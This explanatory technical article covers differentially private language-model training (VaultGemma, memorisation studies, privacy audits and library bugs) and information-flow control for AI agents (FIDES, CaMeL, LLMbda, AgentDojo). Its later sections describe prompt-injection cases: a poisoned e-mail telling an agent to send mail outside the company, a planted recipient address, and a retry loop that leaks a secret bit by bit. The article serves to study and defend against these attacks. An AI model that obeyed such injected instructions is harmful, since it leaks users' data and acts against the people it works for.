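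McKenna and colleagues' main finding is that, for a given amount of computation, the best model is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters and the best ordinary model about 10¹⁰. The computation saved by using a smaller model goes into larger batches and more training. A common rule for ordinary models is 20 training tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10, they typically found that the best ratio was between 1,000 and 100,000.

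For a fixed amount of data and a fixed ε, more computing power eventually stops reducing the loss. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the best achievable loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Reducing it further requires more data or a weaker privacy guarantee (a larger ε). McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take 10²³ operations, data from a billion people and an ε of about 10.

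Computing separate gradients also takes a lot of memory or extra computation. Ordinary training needs only the batch's average gradient, whereas DP-SGD must measure and clip each example's gradient before averaging. For a model with a billion parameters, each of these gradients has a billion entries. *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* describes the two usual solutions as storing all the gradients, which takes a great deal of memory, and computing them more than once to save memory.

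### VaultGemma

Google applied these scaling laws, with some changes, to build VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters and 26 layers. Its design largely follows Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. Its training data are the same 13 trillion tokens Google used for the largest Gemma 2, mostly English web pages, computer code and scientific articles. Google shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to save computation, which allowed larger batches.

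Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Each chip processed four sequences at once and repeated this 64 times per step, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. Over the whole run, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. If Google used the full dataset, each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch and entered about four batches during training. Because each sequence was used so rarely, such modest noise could give ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sinha and McKenna report that the final loss was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction.

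They compare the model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
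| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia with no options given) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This estimate is slightly generous, since VaultGemma came out six years after GPT-2 and trails it on three of the six benchmarks reported for both. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It trails Gemma 3 by the most on TriviaQA, the benchmark that depends most directly on remembering particular facts.

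When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it described the model as, to its knowledge, the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. That still appears to be true in December 2026. VaultGemma was very small even when it was released, and the leading commercial models have no such guarantee for their training data.

Google also tested whether the model reproduces its training text. The team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. No output matched the original text, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some text. The result is consistent with the guarantee but much narrower, since it covers one extraction method and a random sample of text.

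### Facts that the model does not learn

Limiting the influence of each sequence also limits what the model can learn from it. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma essentially does not learn it. That is the intended result for someone's phone number, but the same happens to useful facts that appear in only one sequence.

A model that has not learned a fact may still produce an answer. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked VaultGemma and several ordinary models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model split each article into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed:

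| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, so different data cannot explain the gap between them, although Gemma 2 2B's larger size may explain part of it. VaultGemma and GPT-2 were about equally accurate on the science articles, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have, because they all appeared after 2020.

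Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens a model's predictions. Language models that they fine-tuned with differential privacy spread probability over more candidate tokens, and more so at smaller ε. Similarly, a toy model that produced triples of a person, a food and a place generated more false triples as they added more noise to its counts.

They also measured how often a fact must recur before a model learns it, by training GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts about fictional places, each appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, a pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 that started from random parameters did worse, needing 30 appearances per pass even at ε = 1,311, which gives no meaningful privacy.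 For the pre-trained model at that ε, the paper reports two different figures, 7 and 30 appearances per pass.

These thresholds do not carry over directly to a model like VaultGemma. The experiment used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, and the noise needed for a given ε depends heavily on dataset and batch size. VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and still answers some trivia questions correctly, presumably because the answers occur in a great many of its billions of training sequences. But the experiment supports the general point that private training favours widely repeated facts. Differential privacy guarantees nothing about the truth of the answers, which is a meaning property.

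### Text that occurs many times

Repetition also weakens the privacy guarantee. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's random sample mostly contained text that occurs once, which models rarely memorise anyway. They instead chose 100-token passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The first 50 tokens of each passage had only one continuation in the Pile. After removing trivial cases such as repeated words, they had 14,460 passages.

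VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model from Meta that is closer to VaultGemma in size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. When it had to produce 75 tokens, the figure fell to 4.3%. Private training thus reduced verbatim copying on these passages by about 30%, whereas Google's test found no verbatim copying at all.

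This is consistent with the guarantee, which protects one sequence at a time. Google's data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. By group privacy, five copies at ε = 2 have a combined ε of 10, so they can multiply the probability of an output by up to about 22,000. Suppose a model trained without the passage would complete it correctly with a probability of one in a million. One copy could raise that to at most about seven in a million, but five copies could raise it to as much as 2.2%.

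Five copies are not enough to explain every case. Diwan and colleagues show the model completing the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random. A model that had never seen the hash would have practically no chance of guessing it, and that chance would still be negligible if multiplied by 22,000. The bound for five copies therefore comes almost entirely from the δ term, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. If the training data had contained exactly five copies, this output would be strong evidence of a fault in the proof or the code.

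But five was the study's minimum number of copies, counted in the Pile. Two copies in Google's source data could have become fourteen if the sampling included each one seven times, and at thirteen copies the guarantee already rules nothing out. Google has not released the training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm whether, or how often, any of the passages appeared in it. They also could not rule out that the model predicted some continuations that were not in its training data.

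The same uncertainty affects Diwan and colleagues' second test. They sent the model 200 short prompts that asked for contact details under common first names. Two replies contained information that matched real people, according to a web search. They acknowledge that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

Removing duplicates before training would help, but it would miss paraphrases and private facts scattered across documents. When developers know which person each text came from, Sinha and McKenna recommend making the person the unit of privacy. However, web pages rarely identify everyone whose information they contain.

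### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

A common approach that takes less computation is to start with a model already trained without differential privacy and apply DP-SGD only to fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on new data. For example, a hospital could adapt a public model to its patients' records. The guarantee then covers those records but not the original training text. Sinha and McKenna warn that private fine-tuning does not erase anything the model memorised earlier, so calling the result a private model can create a false sense of security. The risk is greatest when the parameters are public and attackers can inspect them directly.

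The protection also fails for a record that was in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, because pretraining may already have exposed it. To avoid this overlap, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data are public and end in 2020, and tested it on Wikipedia articles written later. On topics in artificial intelligence, 37.7% of claims were accurate after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model had scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at the strictest setting brought no measurable gain. Accuracy fell less on science articles, from 56.1% to 53.6% at ε = 16 and 53.5% at ε = 8.

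Five graduate students also judged some of the articles on artificial intelligence. In the more accurate articles, the source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the claims from the model with ε = 16. Private fine-tuning did not significantly change accuracy on older articles from GPT-J's initial training. Existing knowledge survives private fine-tuning, and there is no reason to expect memorised personal data to be an exception.

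Starting from VaultGemma avoids the gap, since both rounds can then have a guarantee. The price is a much weaker starting model.

### Audits and faulty code

The proof for DP-SGD is about an algorithm, and it protects nobody if the program that actually runs is different. An audit tests the program by attacking it. The attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. Since ε and δ limit the detection rate at any given false-positive rate, a successful attack gives a lower bound on the true ε:

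ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If this lower bound is higher than the ε that the developers claim to have proved, the proof or the code is wrong.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case. A new variant of DP-SGD had reached 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵, a far stronger guarantee than earlier methods offered at that accuracy. The auditors took one image, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern to one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus this image. If a model's loss on the image was below 2.64, they guessed that it had been trained on that image.

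The guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The program had already divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping it, but the code that set the noise mistakenly divided by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096 images, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise.

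An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm it, because a low estimate of ε may only mean that the attack was weak. Audits also usually require many training runs. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that training 1,000 of their small models would have been enough to reject the claimed ε, but training 1,000 copies of a large language model for this purpose is impractical.

In a one-run audit, the auditor prepares many test examples, randomly includes or leaves out each one, trains only one model and then guesses which examples went in. Earlier experiments suggested that, for some algorithms, the resulting lower bound on ε stays below the true value however many examples the auditor uses. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run? (2025)* examines the limits of this method. Neither Google's memorisation test nor the study by Diwan and colleagues compared passages that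 Google had included at random with passages it had left out, so neither is an audit in this sense or gives a lower bound on VaultGemma's ε.

A more common error is in how programs choose their batches. The usual accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example enters each batch independently. Many programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, which is faster. Shuffling uses every example exactly once per pass, so the batches are not independent and the accounting does not apply. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this difference in 2016.

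Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the true guarantees of the two methods can differ substantially. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) then audited models trained with shuffling and found that their developers' accounting had overstated the privacy protection by up to four times, and by up to ten times for two common variants of shuffling.

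VaultGemma's developers also loaded data in uniform batches at first, but switched to Poisson sampling before the final training run. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, while the chips work fastest on fixed amounts of data. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a practical way to do this sampling at large scale. Google's version pads small batches and cuts large ones to a fixed size, and the padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

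In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes inside the code instead of attacking its output. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy result. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, replacing the new noisy results with the recorded ones. With every permitted source of difference fixed, the rest of the program should behave identically in both runs. If it does not, private data have leaked past the noise. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise function differ between the two runs by more than the program's declared limit.

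Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. One program spent the same privacy budget twice but reported it once. In another, one setting reduced the noise to zero. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, scaled its gradients by a number calculated from the exact size of the dataset, which is private when neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. This leak matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and it remained unfixed.

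The tool detected no violation in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the check covers only the pairs of datasets that the testers try, and Google wrote VaultGemma's sampling code separately.

### Machine-checked code

Formal verification can rule out errors that tests might miss. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a library with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. SampCert proves the composition and post-processing rules from first principles, and proves that its programs for generating Laplace and Gaussian noise produce exactly the distributions the theory requires. Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its differential privacy products.

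The noise needs such care because floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for fractions, have gaps between them. A noisy result may be reachable from a true count of 100 but not from 101, so an attacker who sees it can rule out 101 with certainty, however much noise the program added. Researchers have used this flaw to break real systems. SampCert avoids it by drawing whole-number noise with exact arithmetic.

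SampCert does not yet cover language-model training, which uses floating-point arithmetic throughout. De Medeiros and colleagues write that proving privacy for floating-point noise in their system would be a significant challenge. The library also cannot express group privacy or rule out leaks through a program's running time. For a count or a histogram, proofs can now extend from the definition of differential privacy to the code that generates the noise. VaultGemma's guarantee still depends on a proof about DP-SGD and on trust that Google's sampling, clipping and noise match that algorithm.

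## Information-flow control: labels, noninterference and a theorem for AI agents

Differential privacy protects the records a model was trained on. An agent also handles data that arrive while it works, such as private files, passwords and web pages written by strangers. Information-flow control (IFC) labels these data and restricts where they and anything derived from them can go.

Ordinary access control restricts who may open a file but not what happens to its contents afterwards. A program with permission to read a payroll file and update a public web page could copy the payroll data onto the page. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave a general method for blocking such copies, and current defences for AI agents build on it.

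### Labels and how they combine

In Denning's model, every file, variable and user has a label, and a fixed rule determines which labels may flow to which. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret. Public data may flow anywhere, while secret data may flow only to places labelled secret. A result computed from several inputs gets the *join* of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that all of them may flow to. For example, a result computed from public and secret data is labelled secret.

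Labels can also be sets of categories. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records carries both categories, so it may go only to destinations cleared for at least those two. A set of labels with an ordering and joins of this kind is called a lattice. With a lattice, a program can compare the join of a thousand inputs with the destination's label once, instead of checking each input separately.

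These labels protect confidentiality. Integrity labels, which show whether data can be trusted, follow the same pattern. Trusted data may flow anywhere, untrusted data may not flow to places that require trusted data, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs was. The Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data one label of each kind. They also describe finer labels that list people:

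| Kind of label | First document | Second document | Text combining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Integrity | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| People allowed to read it | Ann, Ben, Cara | Ben, Cara, Dev | Ben, Cara |
| People who may have written it | Ann, Ben, Cara | Ben, Cara, Dev | Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev |

### Noninterference and implicit flows

Labels are only a form of bookkeeping. The property they are meant to secure is noninterference, which comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Suppose that a deterministic program takes a public input p and a secret input s, and produces a public output O(p, s). Noninterference then requires that

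O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

The same equation covers integrity if s is the untrusted input and O is the trusted output. The trusted output then stays the same whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies.

Tracking copies is not enough to secure this property. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, describe a program that sets y to 1 and then, if x is 0, sets y to 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y ends up equal to x, although no instruction copies x into y. They call this an *implicit flow*, because the information passes through the choice of which instructions run. An *explicit flow* is a direct transfer, such as an assignment.

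A common way to catch implicit flows is to label the program's current position as well as its data. While the program is inside a branch chosen by secret data, everything it writes becomes secret. But this fails if the program adds labels only in branches that it actually takes. Take a secret bit s and two public variables, a and b, that both start as true:

1. If s is true, set a to false.
2. If a is true, set b to false.

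When s is true, a becomes false and secret. The program then skips the assignment to b, so b stays true and public. When s is false, the program skips the assignment to a, so a stays true and public. The program then sets b to false because a is true, and b stays public because a is public. In both cases b equals s but carries a public label.

Denning and Denning avoid the problem by examining the whole program before it runs, including branches that a particular run would skip. Their method certifies only secure programs, but it rejects some secure ones. For example, it rejects a program for containing an instruction to copy secret data, even if that instruction can never run. They show that any method that certifies only secure programs must reject some secure ones, because a procedure that identified exactly the secure programs could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts.

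Agents often run code that a model has just written, so checking everything in advance is not always practical. An alternative is to stop a program when it is about to change a public variable inside a secret branch. In the example, the program would stop at step 1 whenever s is true. It could no longer copy s into b, but anyone who noticed that it had stopped would learn that s was true.

### A poisoned e-mail in a labelled agent

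Costa and colleagues introduce their system, FIDES, with a scenario in which an employee asks an agent to summarise her recent e-mails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the e-mails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

In the basic version of their design, a program around the model labels every message in the conversation. The context (everything the model has read so far) gets the join of those labels. Each reply gets the context's label, because the program cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the reply.

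The program checks two rules before sending a message. The decision to send it and the details of the call must all be trusted, and every recipient must be allowed to read the contents. If all the e-mails are untrusted and only company staff may read them, the task proceeds as follows, with the last two rows showing alternative replies from the model:

| Event | Label of the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
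| The employee makes her request | Trusted, public | – |
| The model asks to read the e-mails | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| The e-mails enter the context | Untrusted, staff only | – |
| The model obeys the attacker and asks to send a message outside the company | Untrusted, staff only | Refused under both rules |
| The model ignores the attacker and asks to send the summary to the manager | Untrusted, staff only | Refused because the context is untrusted |

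The program blocks the attacker's message without having to recognise it as an attack. Rewording or disguising the injected instruction makes no difference, because the label depends only on where the text came from. But the program also blocks the task the employee wanted done.

Dropping the integrity rule would let the summary through and still keep the e-mails inside the company. But the attacker could then choose which colleague receives which message, so the confidentiality rule alone limits the damage from an injection without preventing it.

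### Separating the planner from the reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

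When the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text in a variable and returns only the variable's name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of that variable. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the output in a second variable and again returns only the name. The privileged model then sends a command to display the second variable to the user. An instruction hidden in the e-mail can corrupt the summary, but it cannot trigger a tool call, because the only model that receives the e-mail's text has no tools.

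Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The displayed text might also persuade the user to do something harmful.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, in which Google DeepMind researchers introduced their system CaMeL, later pointed out another gap in the split between the planner and the quarantined model. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, where an attacker may have planted a different one. The agent would then take the right steps but send the document to the wrong person. The split protects the control flow, meaning which actions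 happen and in what order, but not the values passed from one action to the next.

CaMeL adds labels to those values. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which earlier values each new value came from. Each value carries tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. If a rule for the e-mail tool requires a trusted recipient, an address extracted from an untrusted e-mail fails the test, and the system asks the user to approve the message before sending it.

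Somebody has to write and maintain such rules. Willison also worries that people asked for approval too often will start saying yes to every request.

### Hidden variables in FIDES

The full version of FIDES also hides data in variables, but only when adding the data to the context would give the context a more restrictive label. The planner can still read everything else. This allows it to complete the employee's task:

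1. The planner asks to read the e-mails. FIDES puts their text in a variable, and the context stays trusted and public.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a second variable, labelled untrusted and staff only.
3. The planner asks to send the second variable to the manager. The decision and the recipient are trusted, and the manager may read staff-only data. FIDES sends the message if its policy accepts untrusted text in the body.

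The attacker can still make the summary false or empty, but cannot change who receives it or make the agent do something else. A policy that required the message body to be trusted would block the false summary, but only by blocking every summary of those e-mails.

Some plans depend on what the untrusted data contain. For example, a user may want a calendar event only if one of the e-mails requests a meeting. The planner can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and read only that answer. FIDES records in the label that the answer has only two possible values. A policy can then allow one untrusted bit where it would block untrusted text. The attacker can influence whether the planner creates an event but cannot use that bit to give the planner new instructions.

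Costa and colleagues show that their labelled loop can enforce *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, applying the same sequence of agent steps to two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets must produce the same public data. The agent's choice of steps may still depend on the secrets.

An agent could therefore satisfy explicit secrecy and still reveal a secret through its choice of actions. Suppose it searches the web for a company's name only if a confidential file mentions a merger. Running that search would have the same public effect whatever the file said, so explicit secrecy holds, but anyone who sees the search can infer that the file mentions a merger.

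Costa and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would in practice stop an agent from using any tool with public effects once it had used one that might read secrets. Their analysis treats the model as deterministic, excludes leaks through timing or the size of network packets, and assumes that attackers cannot directly see the prompts and replies.

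### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for agents. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language with operations for prompting a model, making a temporary copy of a conversation, clearing a conversation and running code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. A programmer can build a quarantined model by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, prompting the model within it and then discarding it. The programmer can therefore separate the planner from the reader when needed, instead of relying on a split that is fixed in the system.

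Conversations need labels because they are a kind of memory. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model that x is true. Finally, it asks the model for x, which would reveal the secret. LLMbda stops the program before the second message, because sending it would write to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on the secret.

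Code written by a model runs with at least the label of the conversation that produced it. If the model has read an untrusted web page, everything its code computes is labeled untrusted, so nobody has to inspect the code for malicious instructions.

Garby and colleagues demonstrate the language on an agent whose user wants to send a meeting reminder. An e-mail the agent reads contains a request to send a cancellation instead. A simple agent with a single conversation sent the cancellation. In a safer version, the model writes the whole program before anything reads the e-mail. That program uses a quarantined model to find the sender's address and sends a reminder with fixed wording.

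The e-mail tool in this example accepts only a trusted subject and body, so the injected text cannot change either in any run. The theorem gives this guarantee only for what the policy requires to be trusted. The tool accepts an untrusted recipient, so the attacker might still change the address.

### Randomness and programs that never finish

A model's replies are random, so noninterference for agents has to be defined in terms of probabilities. In the ideal version, if any two starting situations look the same to an observer, every result the observer can see must have the same probability in both.

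Programs that fail to finish complicate this. A program may loop forever, or LLMbda may stop it for breaking a label rule. Either event can depend on a secret, so whether a program finishes can leak information. Most work on information flow accepts this leak and calls the remaining guarantee *termination-insensitive*. Garby and colleagues found that the obvious way to extend this guarantee to programs that make random choices, comparing only the runs that finish, gives the wrong definition.

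A small example shows the difficulty. A program tosses a fair coin to choose its public output, then loops forever if the coin shows heads and a secret bit is 1:

| Secret bit | Outputs heads | Outputs tails | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The secret affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept the program. But among the runs that finish, the probability of heads is 50% in the first row and zero in the second, so the obvious definition would reject it.

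Garby and colleagues instead ask whether two distributions are *compatible*. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities of a visible result x in the two cases. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of not finishing. The two are compatible if there is a third distribution ω, also with a total of at most 1, such that

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x.

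In the coin example, an ω that gives 50% to heads and 50% to tails satisfies both conditions. Informally, the two distributions could become equal if more runs finished. A program that always prints the secret bit fails the test because it prints 0 with certainty in one case and 1 with certainty in the other, so ω would need a total probability of 2.

Under the central theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, any two starting situations that look the same to an observer lead to compatible distributions over the results the observer can see. If every run finishes, compatible distributions are identical. Otherwise, the distance between them, half the sum of the differences |μ(x) − ν(x)|, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the coin example, both numbers are 25%.

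A one-bit leak can be serious if an attacker can repeat it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL had the untaken-branch flaw and that it ran its programs inside an ordinary retry loop that its label tracking did not cover. Whether a security rule blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the labelled program, so the theorem covers every retry within a run. An attacker who can keep restarting the agent from outside might still learn a little each time.

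### The proof and its assumptions

The proof constructs ω from a second, imaginary way of running the program. As soon as a label becomes too restrictive for the observer, the imaginary run skips that part of the computation and returns an empty placeholder. This gives ω the two properties it needs. The imaginary run never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same distribution in both situations. Skipping work can only make a program more likely to finish, so every visible result is at least as probable as in the real run.

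The theorem covers every program in the language, whether a person or a model wrote it, as long as the program does not relabel untrusted data as trusted. Lean has checked each step of the proof. The interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model is also written in Lean, and another theorem shows that the interpreter's results follow the distribution described in the proofs.

The theorem assumes little about the language model, treating it as a fixed function that gives each possible reply a probability based on the text of the conversation. The theorem holds even if the model misinterprets its instructions or follows every injection in its input, and whatever code its replies contain.

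But the replies must depend only on the conversation and fresh randomness. Clearing a conversation removes a secret only if the model has no other memory of it. If a provider kept a profile of the user and fed it into later conversations, information could pass from one conversation to another without a label.

The theorem also assumes that the developer labels every source correctly and places a check on each sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues represent tools and data sources as parts of the program, and acknowledge that a better formal model would include general interactions with outside systems. The theorem compares only final results, so it does not cover leaks through running time.

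### Endorsement and declassification

Many useful tasks require exceptions to strict labels. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill in an untrusted file, the amount and account number have to pass from that file to a payment tool. *Endorsement* is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, and *declassification* is a deliberate decision to treat secret data as public. A login page declassifies one bit about a password whenever it reveals whether a guess was correct.

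A narrow exception can limit an attacker's influence. In an example by Garby and colleagues, an agent asks a quarantined model to categorize an e-mail, then uses the category as the subject line of a reply. If the program endorses only answers from a fixed list of n categories, an attacker can choose among them but cannot write a new subject line. That choice carries at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for eight categories. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound for their version.

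In LLMbda, endorsement has no effect inside a branch that untrusted data controls, so code that the model writes after reading an attacker's web page cannot mark its own results as trusted. For the same reason, a program that checks an untrusted answer against the list of categories must endorse a copy of the answer, test the copy, and release it only if it is on the list. If the program tested the untrusted answer first, the endorsement that followed would have no effect.

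An account number can't come from a short list, so the only justification for endorsing it is that the user chose to rely on the file. IFC cannot show whether the file is trustworthy. The only two successful attacks in tests of an LLMbda agent relied on such an endorsement.

A second version of the theorem shows that endorsement, though it weakens the integrity guarantee, leaves confidentiality intact. Secrets can affect public results only through whether the program finishes, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. Swapping the roles of the two kinds of label gives a similar theorem that declassification leaves integrity intact.

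FIDES can also combine the two kinds of label by letting an agent release secret data if the decision to do so is trusted. The agent may then send the data to an outsider when the user asks, but not when the instruction comes from an injected e-mail. Costa and colleagues reason that a release decided in a trusted context can be assumed intentional.

### How noninterference compares with differential privacy

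Setting ε and δ to zero in the definition of differential privacy, and applying it in both directions, gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Probabilistic noninterference imposes the same requirement, with D and D′ standing for two inputs that differ only in their secret or untrusted parts, so it is the ε = 0 case of the same kind of limit on influence. The termination-insensitive version is slightly weaker. Compatibility implies that μ(S) is at most ν(S) plus the probability that the second program never finishes, which has the form of a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ equal to that probability.

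A training algorithm with ε and δ both at zero would be useless, because the model could not depend on the training data at all. IFC can require zero influence because it restricts only certain outputs. For example, the e-mails may change the summary in any way, as long as they do not change who receives it.

IFC does not distinguish a slight influence from a complete copy. A count of flu cases among a million patients has the same secret label as a single patient's record. A hospital that wants to publish the count has to declassify it. Differential privacy can then limit how much the published number reveals about each patient, which labels cannot do.

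IFC also works only where someone can label data as it enters the system. E-mails can be labeled by sender and files by owner, but training documents leave no labels in a model's parameters, and neither FIDES nor LLMbda traces their influence. If an attacker planted text in the training data, it could affect a planner's decisions even when everything in the prompt was trusted. Differential privacy can limit the effect of such text because it applies to every training record, so no one has to decide which ones to trust.

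Labels also have to stay with data that an agent stores. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. If the agent stores the number without its label, it may treat the number as trusted when it makes the payment. The paper's system keeps the label with the stored value and shows later planners only a description of what the value represents. Like the method of Denning and Denning, it checks the whole plan before running any of it, so it can reject the payment before the agent calls any tools.

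## Information-flow control in tests: attacks blocked, tasks lost and attacks that remain

A noninterference theorem covers every injection an attacker could write, so passing a test cannot strengthen the theorem. Tests instead show how many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete under the label rules and which harmful outcomes the rules permit.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the published tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and the messaging service Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, or attackers' goals, such as stealing money. Testers add text requesting an injection task to data that the agent will read, then give the agent a user task.

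*Utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack. *Security* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker does not achieve their goal. Neither score means much alone, because an agent that refused every request would have perfect security but complete no tasks.

AgentDojo uses fixed functions to check whether attacks succeeded and tasks were completed, and their results can be wrong. Costa and colleagues found attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful although a policy had blocked the tool call. They also found tasks that an agent had completed by guessing. One agent could not read the descriptions of the user's transactions, but still gave the right price for a New Year's gift because only one transaction was dated 1 January.

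### A banking agent written in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks. They ran each of the 144 combinations three times on each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, with its policy checks on and off.

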